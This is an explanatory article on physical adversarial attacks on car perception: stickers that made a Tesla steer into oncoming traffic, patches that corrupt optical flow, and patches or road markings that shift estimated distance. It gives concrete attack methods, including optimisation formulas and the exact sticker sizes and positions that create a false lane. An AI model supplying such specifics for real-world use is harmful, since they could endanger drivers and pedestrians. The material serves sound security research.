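# Physical adversarial attacks on how cars perceive lanes, motion and distance

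## How stickers on the road steered a Tesla

A physical adversarial attack on a car deliberately changes the scene in front of its cameras so that a neural network in the car misreads it. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Modern cars use them to find lane lines and to estimate how nearby things are moving and how far away they are. Stickers, printed patches or painted patterns can make each of these estimates wrong. In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, ran the best-known test on a real car. The team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and a Tesla Model S that was steering itself followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic.

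### From camera to steering wheel

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how cars that steer themselves usually divide the work among several programs. Perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. The car then steers and brakes to follow that path. A mistake in perception affects the later stages unless one of them has other information that contradicts it.

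In lane detection, a network typically marks the lane lines in one image from a front camera, and the car steers to stay between them. Some newer systems combine images from cameras all around the car into a small map that also shows road edges and pedestrian crossings.

The Tesla in the 2019 test had Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system rather than a self-driving one. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, defines Level 2 as a system in which the car continuously steers and controls its speed while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. Even the most automated cars on sale to consumers still need the driver's undivided attention, according to NHTSA. This section concerns Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car centred in its lane. Tesla included it in every new car for nearly seven years. In January 2026 the company stopped including it as standard on new Model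 3 and Model Y orders in North America and moved lane-keeping into a paid subscription, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026).

### Patterns that make a network err

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer, often in a way that a person wouldn't notice. Tencent Keen Security Lab's report on the Tesla test, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reprints the standard illustration, which comes from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added faint, calculated noise, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

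The calculation is short for an attacker who has the network's internals. Let J(X, y) measure how wrong the network is about an image X whose true label is y. The gradient of J gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that increases the error, and the attacker moves each pixel a small step ε that way:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X J(X, y))

This is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has full knowledge of the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the network's internals and has to find a pattern by trial and error, submitting images and observing the outputs, or craft one on a similar network and hope it works on the target too.

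Either kind can be digital, meaning that the attacker edits the image data after the camera records them. A physical attack changes the scene itself, which is harder because the attacker can't control every pixel and the image changes as the camera moves. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, showed how much the changing image matters. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them and photographed the prints from two distances. One attack worked fairly well at half a metre, where a detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones, but it had almost no effect at a metre and a half, where the figures were 27% and 28%. A coarser pattern, made against a different network, worked better from further away. Each pattern worked only within a certain range, which a moving car would pass through in moments.

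Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered this in the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), with a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. The method optimises a pattern's average effect over a distribution of views, rather than its effect in a single view.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined that idea with a second one, which was to stop hiding the change. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that makes a network err when it appears in the camera's view. To train one, they pasted it into many images x, at random locations l and with random rotations and sizes t, and adjusted it to maximise the average log-probability of a chosen wrong label ŷ:

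p̂ = arg max_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A is the operation that pastes patch p into the image, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Because the background varies too, the finished patch works in scenes its maker has never seen. In the demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table correctly with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence.

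Knowing the network still helped a great deal. Some patches that Brown and his co-authors trained on four networks also fooled a fifth, but a patch had to be fairly large to fool an unfamiliar network reliably. When they held a printed patch up to a commercial phone app, it had some effect only if it filled a significant part of the picture. A pattern on asphalt must also work when seen at a steep slant, first as a sliver and then much larger, in sun, shade or headlight beams. An attacker who leaves those variations out of the average may get a pattern that works only from one spot at one time of day.

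### Inside the Model S

The car that Tencent Keen Security Lab examined was a Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the Autopilot hardware and software version 2018.6.1. The lab had already found a way to break into the Autopilot computer, and it used this access to take the software apart and watch it run. A camera image passed through these steps on its way to the steering:

1. The software compressed the brightness range of the raw image, which measured 1280 by 960 pixels, to suit the neural network.
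2. One large network processed the image and produced outputs for many tasks at once, lane detection among them. The lane output was a grid of 640 by 416 values giving the probability of a lane line at each point.
3. Further code traced lines through this grid, discarded those it classed as false and assigned each of the rest a type.
4. The surviving lines went into an internal map, which the software kept updating as the car moved.
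5. A controller located the car in the map and worked out steering instructions, and another program translated these into messages for the power steering.

For its digital tests, the lab substituted its own image just before step 2 and then read the lane probabilities. These were black-box attacks because Tesla had compiled parts of the network into a closed format, so the lab could not use its internals. The lab did not analyse the controller, reasoning that anyone who controls the sensor data can also determine where the car goes.

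### Hiding a line and inventing one

The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Heavy digital noise over the left line erased it from the network's output, while lighter noise changed almost nothing. When they stuck patches around a line on a real road, the left line vanished from the car's central display. But they thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. They concluded that lane recognition was robust and would be hard to disable with unobtrusive marks.

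Because the network was so good at finding lines, the researchers tested whether it would also find one where there was none. They added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane line with high confidence. Then they put some small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car approach with Autosteer on. The car identified the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across, it mistook the line dividing the two directions of traffic, which should have been on its left, for its right-hand line and drove into the oncoming lane. This is a system-level result because it concerns the behavior of the whole vehicle, whereas the erased line was only a component-level result, concerning the output of one network. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time.

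The second attack was much easier than the first, possibly because of how Tesla trained the network. The lab suspected that the training data included many broken and partly covered lines, which are common on real roads. A network that has learned to detect a whole line from scattered fragments will still detect one when part of it is covered. The same training could lead it to mistake a few bright marks in a row for the remains of a line. Intersections make this error more likely because the real lines stop there and nothing nearby competes with the stickers.

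The explanation is a plausible guess. The lab never saw Tesla's training data, and nobody retrained the network with fewer broken lines to see whether false lanes became rarer. Some indirect support comes from newer map-drawing networks, which also fill in road shapes they learned in training. Lou and colleagues gave one of these networks 100 scenes in which the two sides of the road differed, such as forks, and it drew 60 of them as symmetrical without any attack.

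The lab did not publish the road test's success rate, the number of attempts, the car's speed or the size of the stickers. It documented that the error happened on this car, with this software, at an intersection the researchers had chosen. That proves the error is possible but doesn't show how often the car would make it. The lab also concluded that the car's driving decisions depended only on visual lane recognition. That is a lot to infer from one scenario without examining the controller, although the car evidently had no other information that stopped it.

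### The wipers and the gamepad

Accounts of the sticker test often fail to separate it from two other findings that the lab reported at the same time. Tesla's automatic wipers used a camera and a separate network that rated from 0 to 1 how likely the windscreen was to be wet. In a digital attack, a search algorithm found noise, barely visible to people, that raised this "rainy score" for a dry windscreen from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The wipers started when the researchers fed the altered image to the car. The researchers could not reproduce such noise in front of a real camera, so for the physical version they showed generated patterns on a television screen, used the car's response to pick the effective ones, and started the wipers with those.

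The researchers also steered the car remotely with a gamepad, which required hacking the car rather than fooling its camera. They broke into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection and inserted code into the program that sends steering commands. They could then turn the wheel at will, both when the car was parked and when it was travelling at high speed on adaptive cruise control. In software version 2018.24, Tesla closed the security hole that had given them access.

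Tencent Keen Security Lab stated that the lane attack needed no break-in. That is true of the car under attack, but the researchers had used their access to a car of the same model to learn which marks the network would accept. Press coverage blurred such distinctions. MIT Technology Review covered the stickers under the headline *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, though its text did say that the steering takeover used another method. The Register's *You could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into traffic with a few stickers* (2019) said the researchers placed three small squares on the ground, but the three squares were in the edited image, and the lab mentioned only "some small stickers" for the road.

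### Measuring the false lane

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) supplied many of the missing details two years later. The peer-reviewed paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Five of its eight authors belonged to Keen Security Lab, so it is a fuller study by much the same group. It used the same model of car with the same hardware and software versions, so it provides no evidence about later Tesla software.

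Its method has two stages. In the first, a computer searches for the best mark in digital images. The authors described a mark by eight numbers: length, width, distance ahead of the camera, sideways offset, gap between marks, added brightness, angle and number of marks. They measured the distances in centimetres on the real road and used a standard camera model to work out which pixels a mark would cover. A point X to the side of the camera, Y above or below it and Z ahead of it lands on the pixel

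u = F_x · X/Z + c_x,  v = c_y − F_y · Y/Z

where the F values come from calibrating the camera and (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Every mark that the search tries is thus one that somebody could cut out and lay down, and the second stage consists of doing so.

To guide the search, Jing and colleagues scored each mark by dividing the strength of the false lane in the network's output by the total brightness that the mark added to the input, so a faint mark that produced a strong lane scored high. Particle swarm optimisation performed best of the five search algorithms. It moves a group of candidates through the possible settings, pulling each towards the best result it has found and the best that any of them has found. In one comparison, it reached a score of 450 after 87 queries to the network, while shrinking a large mark step by step reached 369 after 1,262 queries.

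The highest-scoring marks were long and thin. One was 1 cm wide and 92 cm long, lay almost 14 metres ahead of the camera and was only 12 levels brighter than the ground on a 0-to-255 scale. The search found a working mark in all five scenes tested, but scores ranged from 108 at a dirty corner to 579 on clean, bright ground. Turning the mark away from the direction of travel weakened it. For false lines on the left, the average score fell from 466 for a straight mark to 268 at 30 degrees.

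For the road test, the researchers could not control the stickers' brightness precisely, so they used white ones, which were brighter than the digital optimum. They laid either one strip 1.5 metres long and 1 cm wide, or two 40 cm strips with a 70 cm gap between them. They recorded the network's output in 60 frames as the car drove from 15 metres away to 3. The single straight strip produced a false lane over most of that approach, in both bright and dim light, even though the researchers had optimised the mark on a single image, without the averaging over views that Brown's patches needed. This is probably because a thin white strip looks like a lane marking from any distance. The sticker is therefore more like a forged road marking than like the toaster patch, whose pattern means nothing to a person. The researchers call their strips hardly noticeable, but they judged this by eye and by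 the brightness sum, and did not test it on drivers.

The last experiment repeated the 2019 drive. With Autosteer on and nobody touching the controls, the car entered a crossroads at an average speed above 40 km/h, detected the false lane, moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane. Again, the number of attempts is not reported.

The authors argue that a driver would have had no time to intervene, because the swerve took 0.918 seconds and people need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected. The 0.918 seconds appears to have been calculated. At 40 km/h a car covers 10.2 metres in that time, exactly twice the 5.1 metres of the swerve, as it would on a straight path at 30 degrees to the road. A car driving straight ahead cannot switch to such a path instantly. To move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, it would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres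 per second squared, which is greater than that of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can hold. The real swerve must have taken longer, but the paper does not record how much longer.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates false lines as less effective than the patch introduced in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, which looks like a dirty stretch of asphalt. It still treats false lines as the more severe weakness because they are so easy to lay.

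## How a printed patch corrupts estimates of motion

Estimating motion takes at least two images. Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel between two video frames, given as a vector (u, v), where u is the horizontal shift in pixels and v the vertical shift. To calculate it, a program must find where each small piece of the first frame has moved in the second. Classical methods search for the flow that best preserves the brightness of every point while changing smoothly across the image. Since 2015, researchers have also trained neural networks to produce the flow directly, which is usually faster.

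The standard measure of accuracy is end-point error (EPE), the average distance in pixels between the estimated vectors (û, v̂) and the true ones, taken over all N pixels:

EPE = (1/N) · Σ √((û − u)² + (v̂ − v)²)

### Optical flow in production cars

According to *Optical Flow for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a car could use flow to track other road users, work out its own movement or separate moving objects from the background. Some production cars use it. Bosch's *Operation principle of the multi purpose camera* describes a front camera that tracks pixels between frames to find raised objects beside the road, such as kerbs and safety barriers. Safe Car News reports that the camera's software runs on Renesas's V3H chip, which TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Bosch Multi Purpose Camera 3* found in a camera for the 2020–2021 Land Rover Defender. Daimler's 6D-Vision combines flow with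 a stereo camera to detect whether pedestrians and vehicles are moving, and how fast. It was due to go into Mercedes production cars, according to Deutscher Zukunftspreis, a German innovation prize.

It is less clear whether any of these cars calculates flow with a neural network. Bosch presents optical flow and neural networks as separate processing paths, and Renesas lists dense optical flow and neural networks as separate functions of its *R-Car V3H* chip. This suggests that flow is calculated with a classical algorithm, though neither company says so outright. The difference matters because patches have badly disrupted some flow networks but hardly affected the classical methods that researchers tested.

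### A patch that reverses the flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, adapted the adversarial patch from image classifiers to flow networks. They pasted a circular patch into both frames of a pair and compared the resulting flow (ũ, ṽ) with the flow (u, v) that the same network produced from the untouched frames. They then adjusted the patch p to minimise the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

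p̂ = arg min_p E[ (u, v)·(ũ, ṽ) / (‖(u, v)‖ ‖(ũ, ṽ)‖) ]

E is an average over image pairs, positions, rotations of up to 10 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, so the optimisation again covers a range of viewing conditions.

Suppose the original flow at one pixel is (3, 0), a movement of three pixels to the right, and the patch turns it into (−3, 0). The dot product is −9 and the product of the lengths is 9, so the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. If the original flow was correct, the error at that pixel is 6. A flow of (−30, 0) would also give a cosine of −1, but the error would be 33. The optimisation therefore favours a reversed direction regardless of the size of the error. The researchers measured the error afterwards.

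Training the patch didn't require knowing the real motion, because the network's own output served as the ground truth. KITTI, a public collection of recordings made from a car, had only 200 suitable annotated examples, but this method allowed training on about 32,000 frames. An attacker could do the same with any video.

The researchers used the true flow that comes with KITTI 2015 for the evaluation and tested networks of two designs. An encoder-decoder condenses the frames step by step into a coarse summary, then expands it into a full flow map. A spatial pyramid estimates the motion on a much smaller copy of the frames, then refines it on larger ones. The table gives the end-point errors in pixels. For the "own patch" column, the researchers trained a separate patch on each network, with each patch covering 2.1% of the image. They trained the universal patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together,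 then tested it on all the networks.

| Method | Design | No patch | Own patch | Universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 82.41 | 86.12 |
| FlowNet2 | encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 38.57 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net | spatial pyramid | 11.03 | 11.86 | 11.01 |
| SpyNet | spatial pyramid | 20.26 | 21.22 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | spatial pyramid | 17.49 | 18.73 | 17.44 |
| LDOF | classical | 9.20 | not tested | 9.17 |
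| EpicFlow | classical | 4.52 | not tested | 4.66 |

FlowNetC's errors extended far beyond the patch. In the universal test, the error was still 80.69 pixels when the researchers excluded the patch area. A patch covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb the flow in up to half of it.

The universal patch was a black-box attack on FlowNetC, which was not used directly in its training. But the patch was trained partly on FlowNet2, which contains a FlowNetC, so the training was not entirely independent of the target. The patch also transferred only to a network that was already fragile. It had no effect on PWC-Net, although the researchers had trained the patch partly on that network.

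The two classical methods were nearly immune, but this may not hold for every classical motion algorithm. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch displaying moving content to mislead feature-based visual odometry in simulation. This type of odometry estimates the camera's own movement by following distinctive points. *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Yaakoby and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported that a passive patch could significantly increase the error of a visual odometry model.

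Ranjan and colleagues also printed the universal patch and filmed it in a real scene. FlowNetC's flow estimates broke down whether or not the camera moved, and recovered when a person covered the patch. The attack on FlowNet2 worked better when the camera moved. They did not print patches for the more robust networks or report error figures for the printed patch. In an interview in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2019* (2019), Ranjan warned that a patch on the street could ruin a self-driving car's flow predictions. The printed test makes that plausible for a car running FlowNetC, but no car was driven in the test, and nothing acted on the faulty flow.

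### Why FlowNetC failed

Ranjan and colleagues blamed the encoder-decoder design. They pasted the patch onto an image of random noise and used that image as both input frames, so the correct flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the encoder spread the patch's influence over the whole image and the decoder amplified it. PWC-Net also produced large false motions at its coarsest levels, even without a patch, but its finer levels corrected them.

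Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a mistake in the earlier experiment. Ranjan's group had scaled the pixel values for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how they were scaled in training. With the correct scaling, a 2.1% patch raised FlowNet2's error only from 10.07 to 12.40, even at the most damaging position in the image. The error of FlowNetC, a network from 2015, still rose from 11.50 to 52.66, so the earlier finding of severe vulnerability now rested largely on that one network.

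Their results also included a counterexample to the encoder-decoder explanation. FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder with no pyramid, yet its error rose only from 14.33 to 17.35. It differs from FlowNetC mainly in lacking a correlation layer, which scores how well features from the first frame match features from the second.

A repetitive pattern makes this comparison ambiguous because each stripe matches the next one as well as it matches itself. Researchers call this the aperture problem because people have the same difficulty when they look at moving stripes through a small hole. In FlowNetC, each feature entering the correlation layer depends on a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. A patch 102 pixels wide can fill that window completely, leaving no other detail to match. Later layers then spread the ambiguous signal to the surrounding area. The corresponding window is 631 pixels wide in PWC-Net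 and 106 in RAFT, a widely used network from 2020. RAFT also compares every pixel with every other, so it uses information from a still wider area.

To locate the fault inside FlowNetC, Schrodi and colleagues ran the network with a patch of random noise and saved its internal features. They then ran it with an adversarial patch in the same place and swapped in the saved features, one component at a time. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error from 25.95 to 12.67. Replacing the output of a branch that bypasses this layer did not reduce the error, which was 28.36. Replacing the features that enter the correlation layer cut the error to 11.31, so the swaps alone don't show whether the fault lies in the layer or in its inputs. But the attacked and unattacked features looked similar before the correlation layer and very different after it, which fits the aperture explanation.

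If repetition is the cause, an attacker shouldn't need to optimise the patch. The researchers tested this by moving a disc of thin black and white vertical stripes around the image. Thin, high-contrast stripes worked best. At the worst position, a disc covering 2.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12, not far below the optimised patch's 52.66. FlowNet2's error reached 21.63, well above the optimised patch's 12.40, so the optimisation had not found the worst pattern for that network. The median over all positions was only 12.08, though, and an attacker would have trouble keeping a real object at the worst position in a moving camera's view.

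Schrodi and colleagues then redesigned FlowNetC with more layers before the correlation step, which widened its window from 31 to 103 pixels. The new network's worst-case error under the striped disc was 13.08, compared with 46.12 for the original. Some of the gain could have come from RAFT's better training procedure, which they had also adopted, but robustness generally improved with window size across the several sizes they tried. They also made RAFT less robust by giving it FlowNetC's original encoder and removing a second encoder that it uses for context. Its worst-case error under the disc rose from 8.69 to 19.12, but only to 10.09 when they removed the context encoder alone. These experiments are much stronger evidence for blaming the narrow window than Ranjan's group had for blaming the encoder-decoder design.

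The same researchers also tested digital attacks, in which the attacker has access to the network and the live images. By changing every pixel slightly, they made flow networks output whatever motion they chose, including a flow field in the shape of the number 42. The effect largely disappeared when they tried to use a single faint pattern for all images.

### Defences that damage the picture

Another defence is to remove the patch before the flow network processes the image. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two filters that do this on seven flow networks. Both detect blocks of the image where brightness changes unusually sharply. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) darkens these blocks, and Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) fills them in with surrounding colours.

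Real streets also contain sharp edges, and the filters removed some of them. Both filters made every network less accurate on clean images. For GMA, a more recent network, LGS raised the end-point error from 0.61 to 1.55.

The researchers measured robustness by comparing each network's flow with and without a patch, excluding the patch area. FlowNetC's output changed by an average of 73.74 pixels without a defence and 3.75 with LGS. When they designed the patch to evade LGS, the output changed by 23.36 pixels. Both defences made the other six networks less robust under every attack tested. With the ordinary patch, for example, RAFT's output changed by 0.33 pixels without a defence and 1.45 with LGS.

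The worse scores don't always mean less accurate flow. The filters measure sharpness relative to the rest of the image, so a very sharp patch can cause them to filter mainly the patch and leave more of the real scene intact. In one example, a patch made the flow of a defended RAFT more accurate across large areas, but the change still counted as a loss of robustness in the score. The drop in accuracy on clean images is therefore the clearer argument against these defences.

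### Newer networks and infrared light

Without any defence, the newer networks did well against patches in Scheurer's tests. The ordinary patch changed the flow only slightly more for GMA (0.56 pixels) and FlowFormer (0.57) than for RAFT. These networks generally gave the patch the correct flow of zero, since it was not moving relative to the camera.

Ordinary driving conditions can cause them more trouble. *Optical Flow for Autonomous Driving* shows RAFT failing when a pedestrian steps out of the dark into a car's headlights, because the change in brightness keeps it from matching one frame to the next. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) tested nine flow models on images with added noise, blur, rain, snow and other disturbances, and found that all nine were sensitive to them.

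Physical attacks on optical flow remain rare. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a review of the field, described only the one by Ranjan's group. More recently, You, Jiang and colleagues attacked RAFT and PWC-Net with infrared lights, which people can't see but many cameras can record (*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, 2026). The lights change between frames, so the same surface looks bright in one image and dark in the next. A search algorithm tried different light levels on the real device, using the flow network's output as feedback. The researchers then trained a small network on the results to control the lights in real time.

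The researchers tested the attack without a car, by mounting nine lights on a plastic plate and moving it along a track inside a black box, with the camera 30 to 120 centimetres away. The intended attacker is also different, since the lights are meant to hide the object that carries them, such as a car evading a traffic camera. The attack also needs a camera without an infrared filter.

The study by You and colleagues used an "invisibility" score, which approaches 1 as the estimated flow becomes blank, and did not report end-point error. With RAFT set to 12 refinement steps, the score was already 0.820 without an attack and rose to 0.919 with one. In a separate test, RAFT's score under attack fell from 0.929 when the plate moved at 6 centimetres per second to 0.838 at 33 centimetres per second, which is only about 1.2 km/h. The researchers gave no unattacked scores for those speeds, so it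 is unclear how much effect remained at the top speed.

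## How a printed patch changes estimated distance

Monocular depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel of a single camera image. It appeals to carmakers because a camera costs much less than lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Cheng, Liang and colleagues, in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022), report that Tesla has built the technique into Autopilot, but they and later researchers attacked openly available networks rather than Tesla's own.

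### Why one image cannot fix distance

A large object far away can cover the same pixels as a small one nearby. If an object of height H covers s pixels from top to bottom and the camera's focal length is f pixels, its distance is

z = f · H / s

With a focal length of 720 pixels, an object 54 pixels tall in the image may be a car 1.5 metres tall at 20 metres or a van 2 metres tall at about 27 metres. The network can measure the height in pixels, s, from the image, but it has to estimate the real height, H, from the object's appearance.

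Other cues narrow the range of possible distances. On a flat road, a more distant object touches the ground closer to the horizon. For a camera mounted 1.65 metres up, the car's tyres would meet the road about 59 pixels below the horizon and the van's about 45. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) cites van Dijk and de Croon, who argued that networks depend on vertical position and texture. These cues are usually reliable in ordinary traffic, but they are only regularities that the network learned from its training images, and a printed pattern can disturb them.

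### Setting a false distance

By their own account, Yamanaka and colleagues were the first to attack depth estimation in real scenes. They chose a false distance d_t and trained a patch P to make the network F output that distance wherever the patch appeared. Their loss has three terms:

L = Σ |d_t − F(I + P)| + α · L_NPS + β · L_TV

The first term adds up the gap between the chosen and estimated distances over the patch's pixels when the patch is in image I. L_NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. L_TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras tend to capture inaccurately when photographing the print. The weights α and β balance the three terms. As in Expectation Over Transformation, the researchers randomly varied the patch's size, brightness, rotation and perspective during training.

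Patches designed to produce distance estimates of 3 metres or 150 metres were tested on two networks, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues. In digital tests, Guo's network estimated roughly the chosen distance for the patch area. The patches had a limited effect on Lee's network, perhaps because it is more complex.

The printed patches behaved much the same. They fooled Guo's network both upright and tilted 15 degrees to either side. The 150-metre patch hardly affected Lee's network near the bottom of the image, where the network tends to estimate short distances, but it worked better near the top. Relying on vertical position is a weakness in principle, but here it protected the network. This is a problem for an attacker, since the obstacles closest to a car usually appear low in the image.

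False distances appeared only near the patch, whereas the patch that Ranjan and colleagues used against optical flow disturbed much of the frame. Yamanaka's group published example depth maps but no average errors, so it is hard to say how reliably the printed patches worked.

### A patch on the back of a car

Cheng and colleagues set out to shift a whole vehicle with a small patch. Their main loss therefore covers every pixel of the vehicle, and it pushes the reciprocal of the estimated depth D towards zero, which corresponds to an infinite distance:

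L_a = E[ MSE( M / D(R′), 0 ) ]

R′ is a street scene containing the patched vehicle, M selects the vehicle's pixels, MSE is the mean squared error, and E is again an average over scenes and viewing conditions. A second term shrinks the patch while the optimisation moves its borders to the most sensitive part of the vehicle. A third term makes the patch look like rust or dirt, but this disguise weakens the attack. In one comparison, weighting the third term ten times more heavily cut the depth error from 7.69 metres to 1.44.

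White-box attacks on three networks used a vehicle pasted 7 metres ahead of the camera in 100 KITTI scenes, with the patch covering a ninth of its rear. The mean error over the vehicle was 16.84 metres for Monodepth2, 15.23 for DepthHints and 6.31 for Manydepth. The error depended on both the training loss and the patch's position. On Monodepth2, a patch trained to change only its own area caused an error of 8.47 metres, while one trained on the whole vehicle caused 14.95 in the same spot. Patches of the same size in eight other fixed spots caused errors of between 3.23 and 9.69 metres.

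An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses would cause much smaller errors in some cases. In a separate test by Cheng and colleagues, a patch trained on Monodepth2 caused an error of 12.84 metres on that network, 1.9 metres on DepthHints and 0.3 metres on Manydepth. Monodepth2 was easier to attack with a patch trained on another network, as one trained on DepthHints caused an error of about 9 metres.

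For the road test, the researchers stuck a printed patch on a BMW X1 and followed the car at 7 to 10 metres, filming with an iPhone 11. They drove each of three routes once without the patch and once with it, then ran Monodepth2 on the video. They turned each depth map into a 3D point cloud and gave it to PointPillars, a network that finds objects in point clouds.

| Route | Depth error, no patch | Depth error, patch | Car detected, no patch | Car detected, patch |
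|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 m | 6.73 m | 98.32% | 9.62% |
| 2 | 0.77 m | 8.92 m | 85.92% | 2.70% |
| 3 | 0.62 m | 7.68 m | 86.57% | 2.49% |
| All frames | 0.64 m | 7.77 m | 90.70% | 5.16% |

Each condition was driven only once, so light and traffic could explain some of the difference on each route, but they are unlikely to explain such a large drop on all three. The results are strong evidence that the patch still works despite printing, turning and changing light, at least at close range and against a known network. In the digital tests on Monodepth2, the error shrank with distance but stayed above 3 metres at distances up to 35 metres.

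The researchers drove, and neither network controlled the steering or brakes. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so a constant 6-metre error would delay its braking by about that long if it relied on this estimate alone. Failing to detect the vehicle at all would be more serious, but PointPillars had only the corrupted points. As Cheng's group acknowledges, a detector that also used the colour image might still find the car, although the estimated distance would still be wrong.

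The group also tried five simple defences that alter the image before the network processes it, such as compressing it or adding noise. Four left an error of more than 5 metres. The fifth, a median blur, weakened the attack but made the estimates for unpatched vehicles much worse. The patch filters for optical flow have a similar trade-off.

### From one patch to a whole car or a stretch of road

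A flat patch on a car's rear has little effect when the camera sees the car from the side. Zheng, Lin and colleagues instead covered the entire vehicle in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Their attack, 3D2Fool, repeats a small square pattern across the bodywork. They trained the pattern in the driving simulator CARLA, on views from all sides at 3 to 15 metres, with added glare, shadow, rain and fog.

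In simulation, the texture caused a mean error of 12.75 metres on Monodepth2, and more than 20 metres from some angles. Sunny or rainy weather reduced the effect by less than 4%. Robustdepth, a network trained on simulated bad weather, had an error of only 2.24 metres, which suggests that varied training images offer some protection even when they weren't designed to counter attacks.

The physical test used a Tesla Model Y at 1:24 scale. In 300 phone photographs, the texture caused Monodepth2 to make distance errors of 10.21 metres outdoors and 10.67 metres indoors, compared with just over a metre for the plain model car. These are metres in the network's output, not physical distances, because a 1:24 model half a metre away looks about as large as a real car 12 metres away. The photographs show that the colours and shapes survive printing. They are weaker evidence about a full-sized car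 in traffic, and people would easily notice a car covered in a repeating pattern.

In *Beware of Road Markings* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues removed another limit, the need to put the patch on the obstacle. They first calculated which pixels most affected the estimated depth of an object. In all eight networks they examined, many of those pixels lay on the road just in front of the object. They attribute this to the road's edges, which converge predictably, and its width, which gives a scale for whatever stands on it.

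Their attack, AdvRM, is a patch disguised as a road marking, as wide as the lane and about 4.5 metres long. Because some of the networks use arbitrary depth units, the researchers measured the effect as a mean relative shift ratio, calculated over the obstacle's pixels:

ξ = Σ (depth with patch − depth without patch) / Σ (depth without patch)

A ratio of 0 means no change, and a ratio of 1 means that the estimated depth has doubled. The average over the eight networks was 1.507, which the paper equates to an obstacle at 12 metres appearing to be at 30. Much of that average comes from DPT, whose ratio was 4.488. The other seven networks averaged 1.08. For Depth Anything, a newer network trained on a very large collection of images, the ratio was 0.497, equivalent to moving the obstacle from 12 metres to 18. The conversion to metres assumes that a network's depth values are proportional to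 real distance.

A patch on the road can change the estimated distance to types of obstacle it wasn't trained with, though the effect is sometimes weaker. On Monodepth2, a patch trained with pedestrians shifted the estimated distance to cars by 1.312, compared with 2.442 for one trained with cars. On another network, GLPN, the pedestrian patch had no useful effect on roadblocks. The obstacle's position also matters. In the main tests, the obstacle stood at the far edge of the patch, and the effect on two of three networks declined as the gap between patch and obstacle grew.

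AdvRM is a white-box attack, and patches trained on one network had practically no effect on others. Liu and colleagues tested it physically on a printed road at 1:50 scale, where it shifted Monodepth2's estimate of a model car's distance by an average of 1.088.

All these patterns work on every passing car, which makes them easier to discover. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch that stays harmless until someone shines coloured light on it or places an object, such as a traffic cone, nearby. It can make an obstacle appear nearer or farther away, depending on the trigger. They tested it on four depth networks and on systems that recognise signs and other objects.

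### Projected light and scratched lenses

An attacker can also project a pattern instead of printing one. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) shone patterns onto objects with an ordinary projector. They projected a candidate pattern, photographed the scene, ran the depth network on the photograph and used the result to choose the next candidates. This black-box attack needs only the network's estimated depth. It also avoids the usual gap between simulation and reality, since every trial happens in the real scene.

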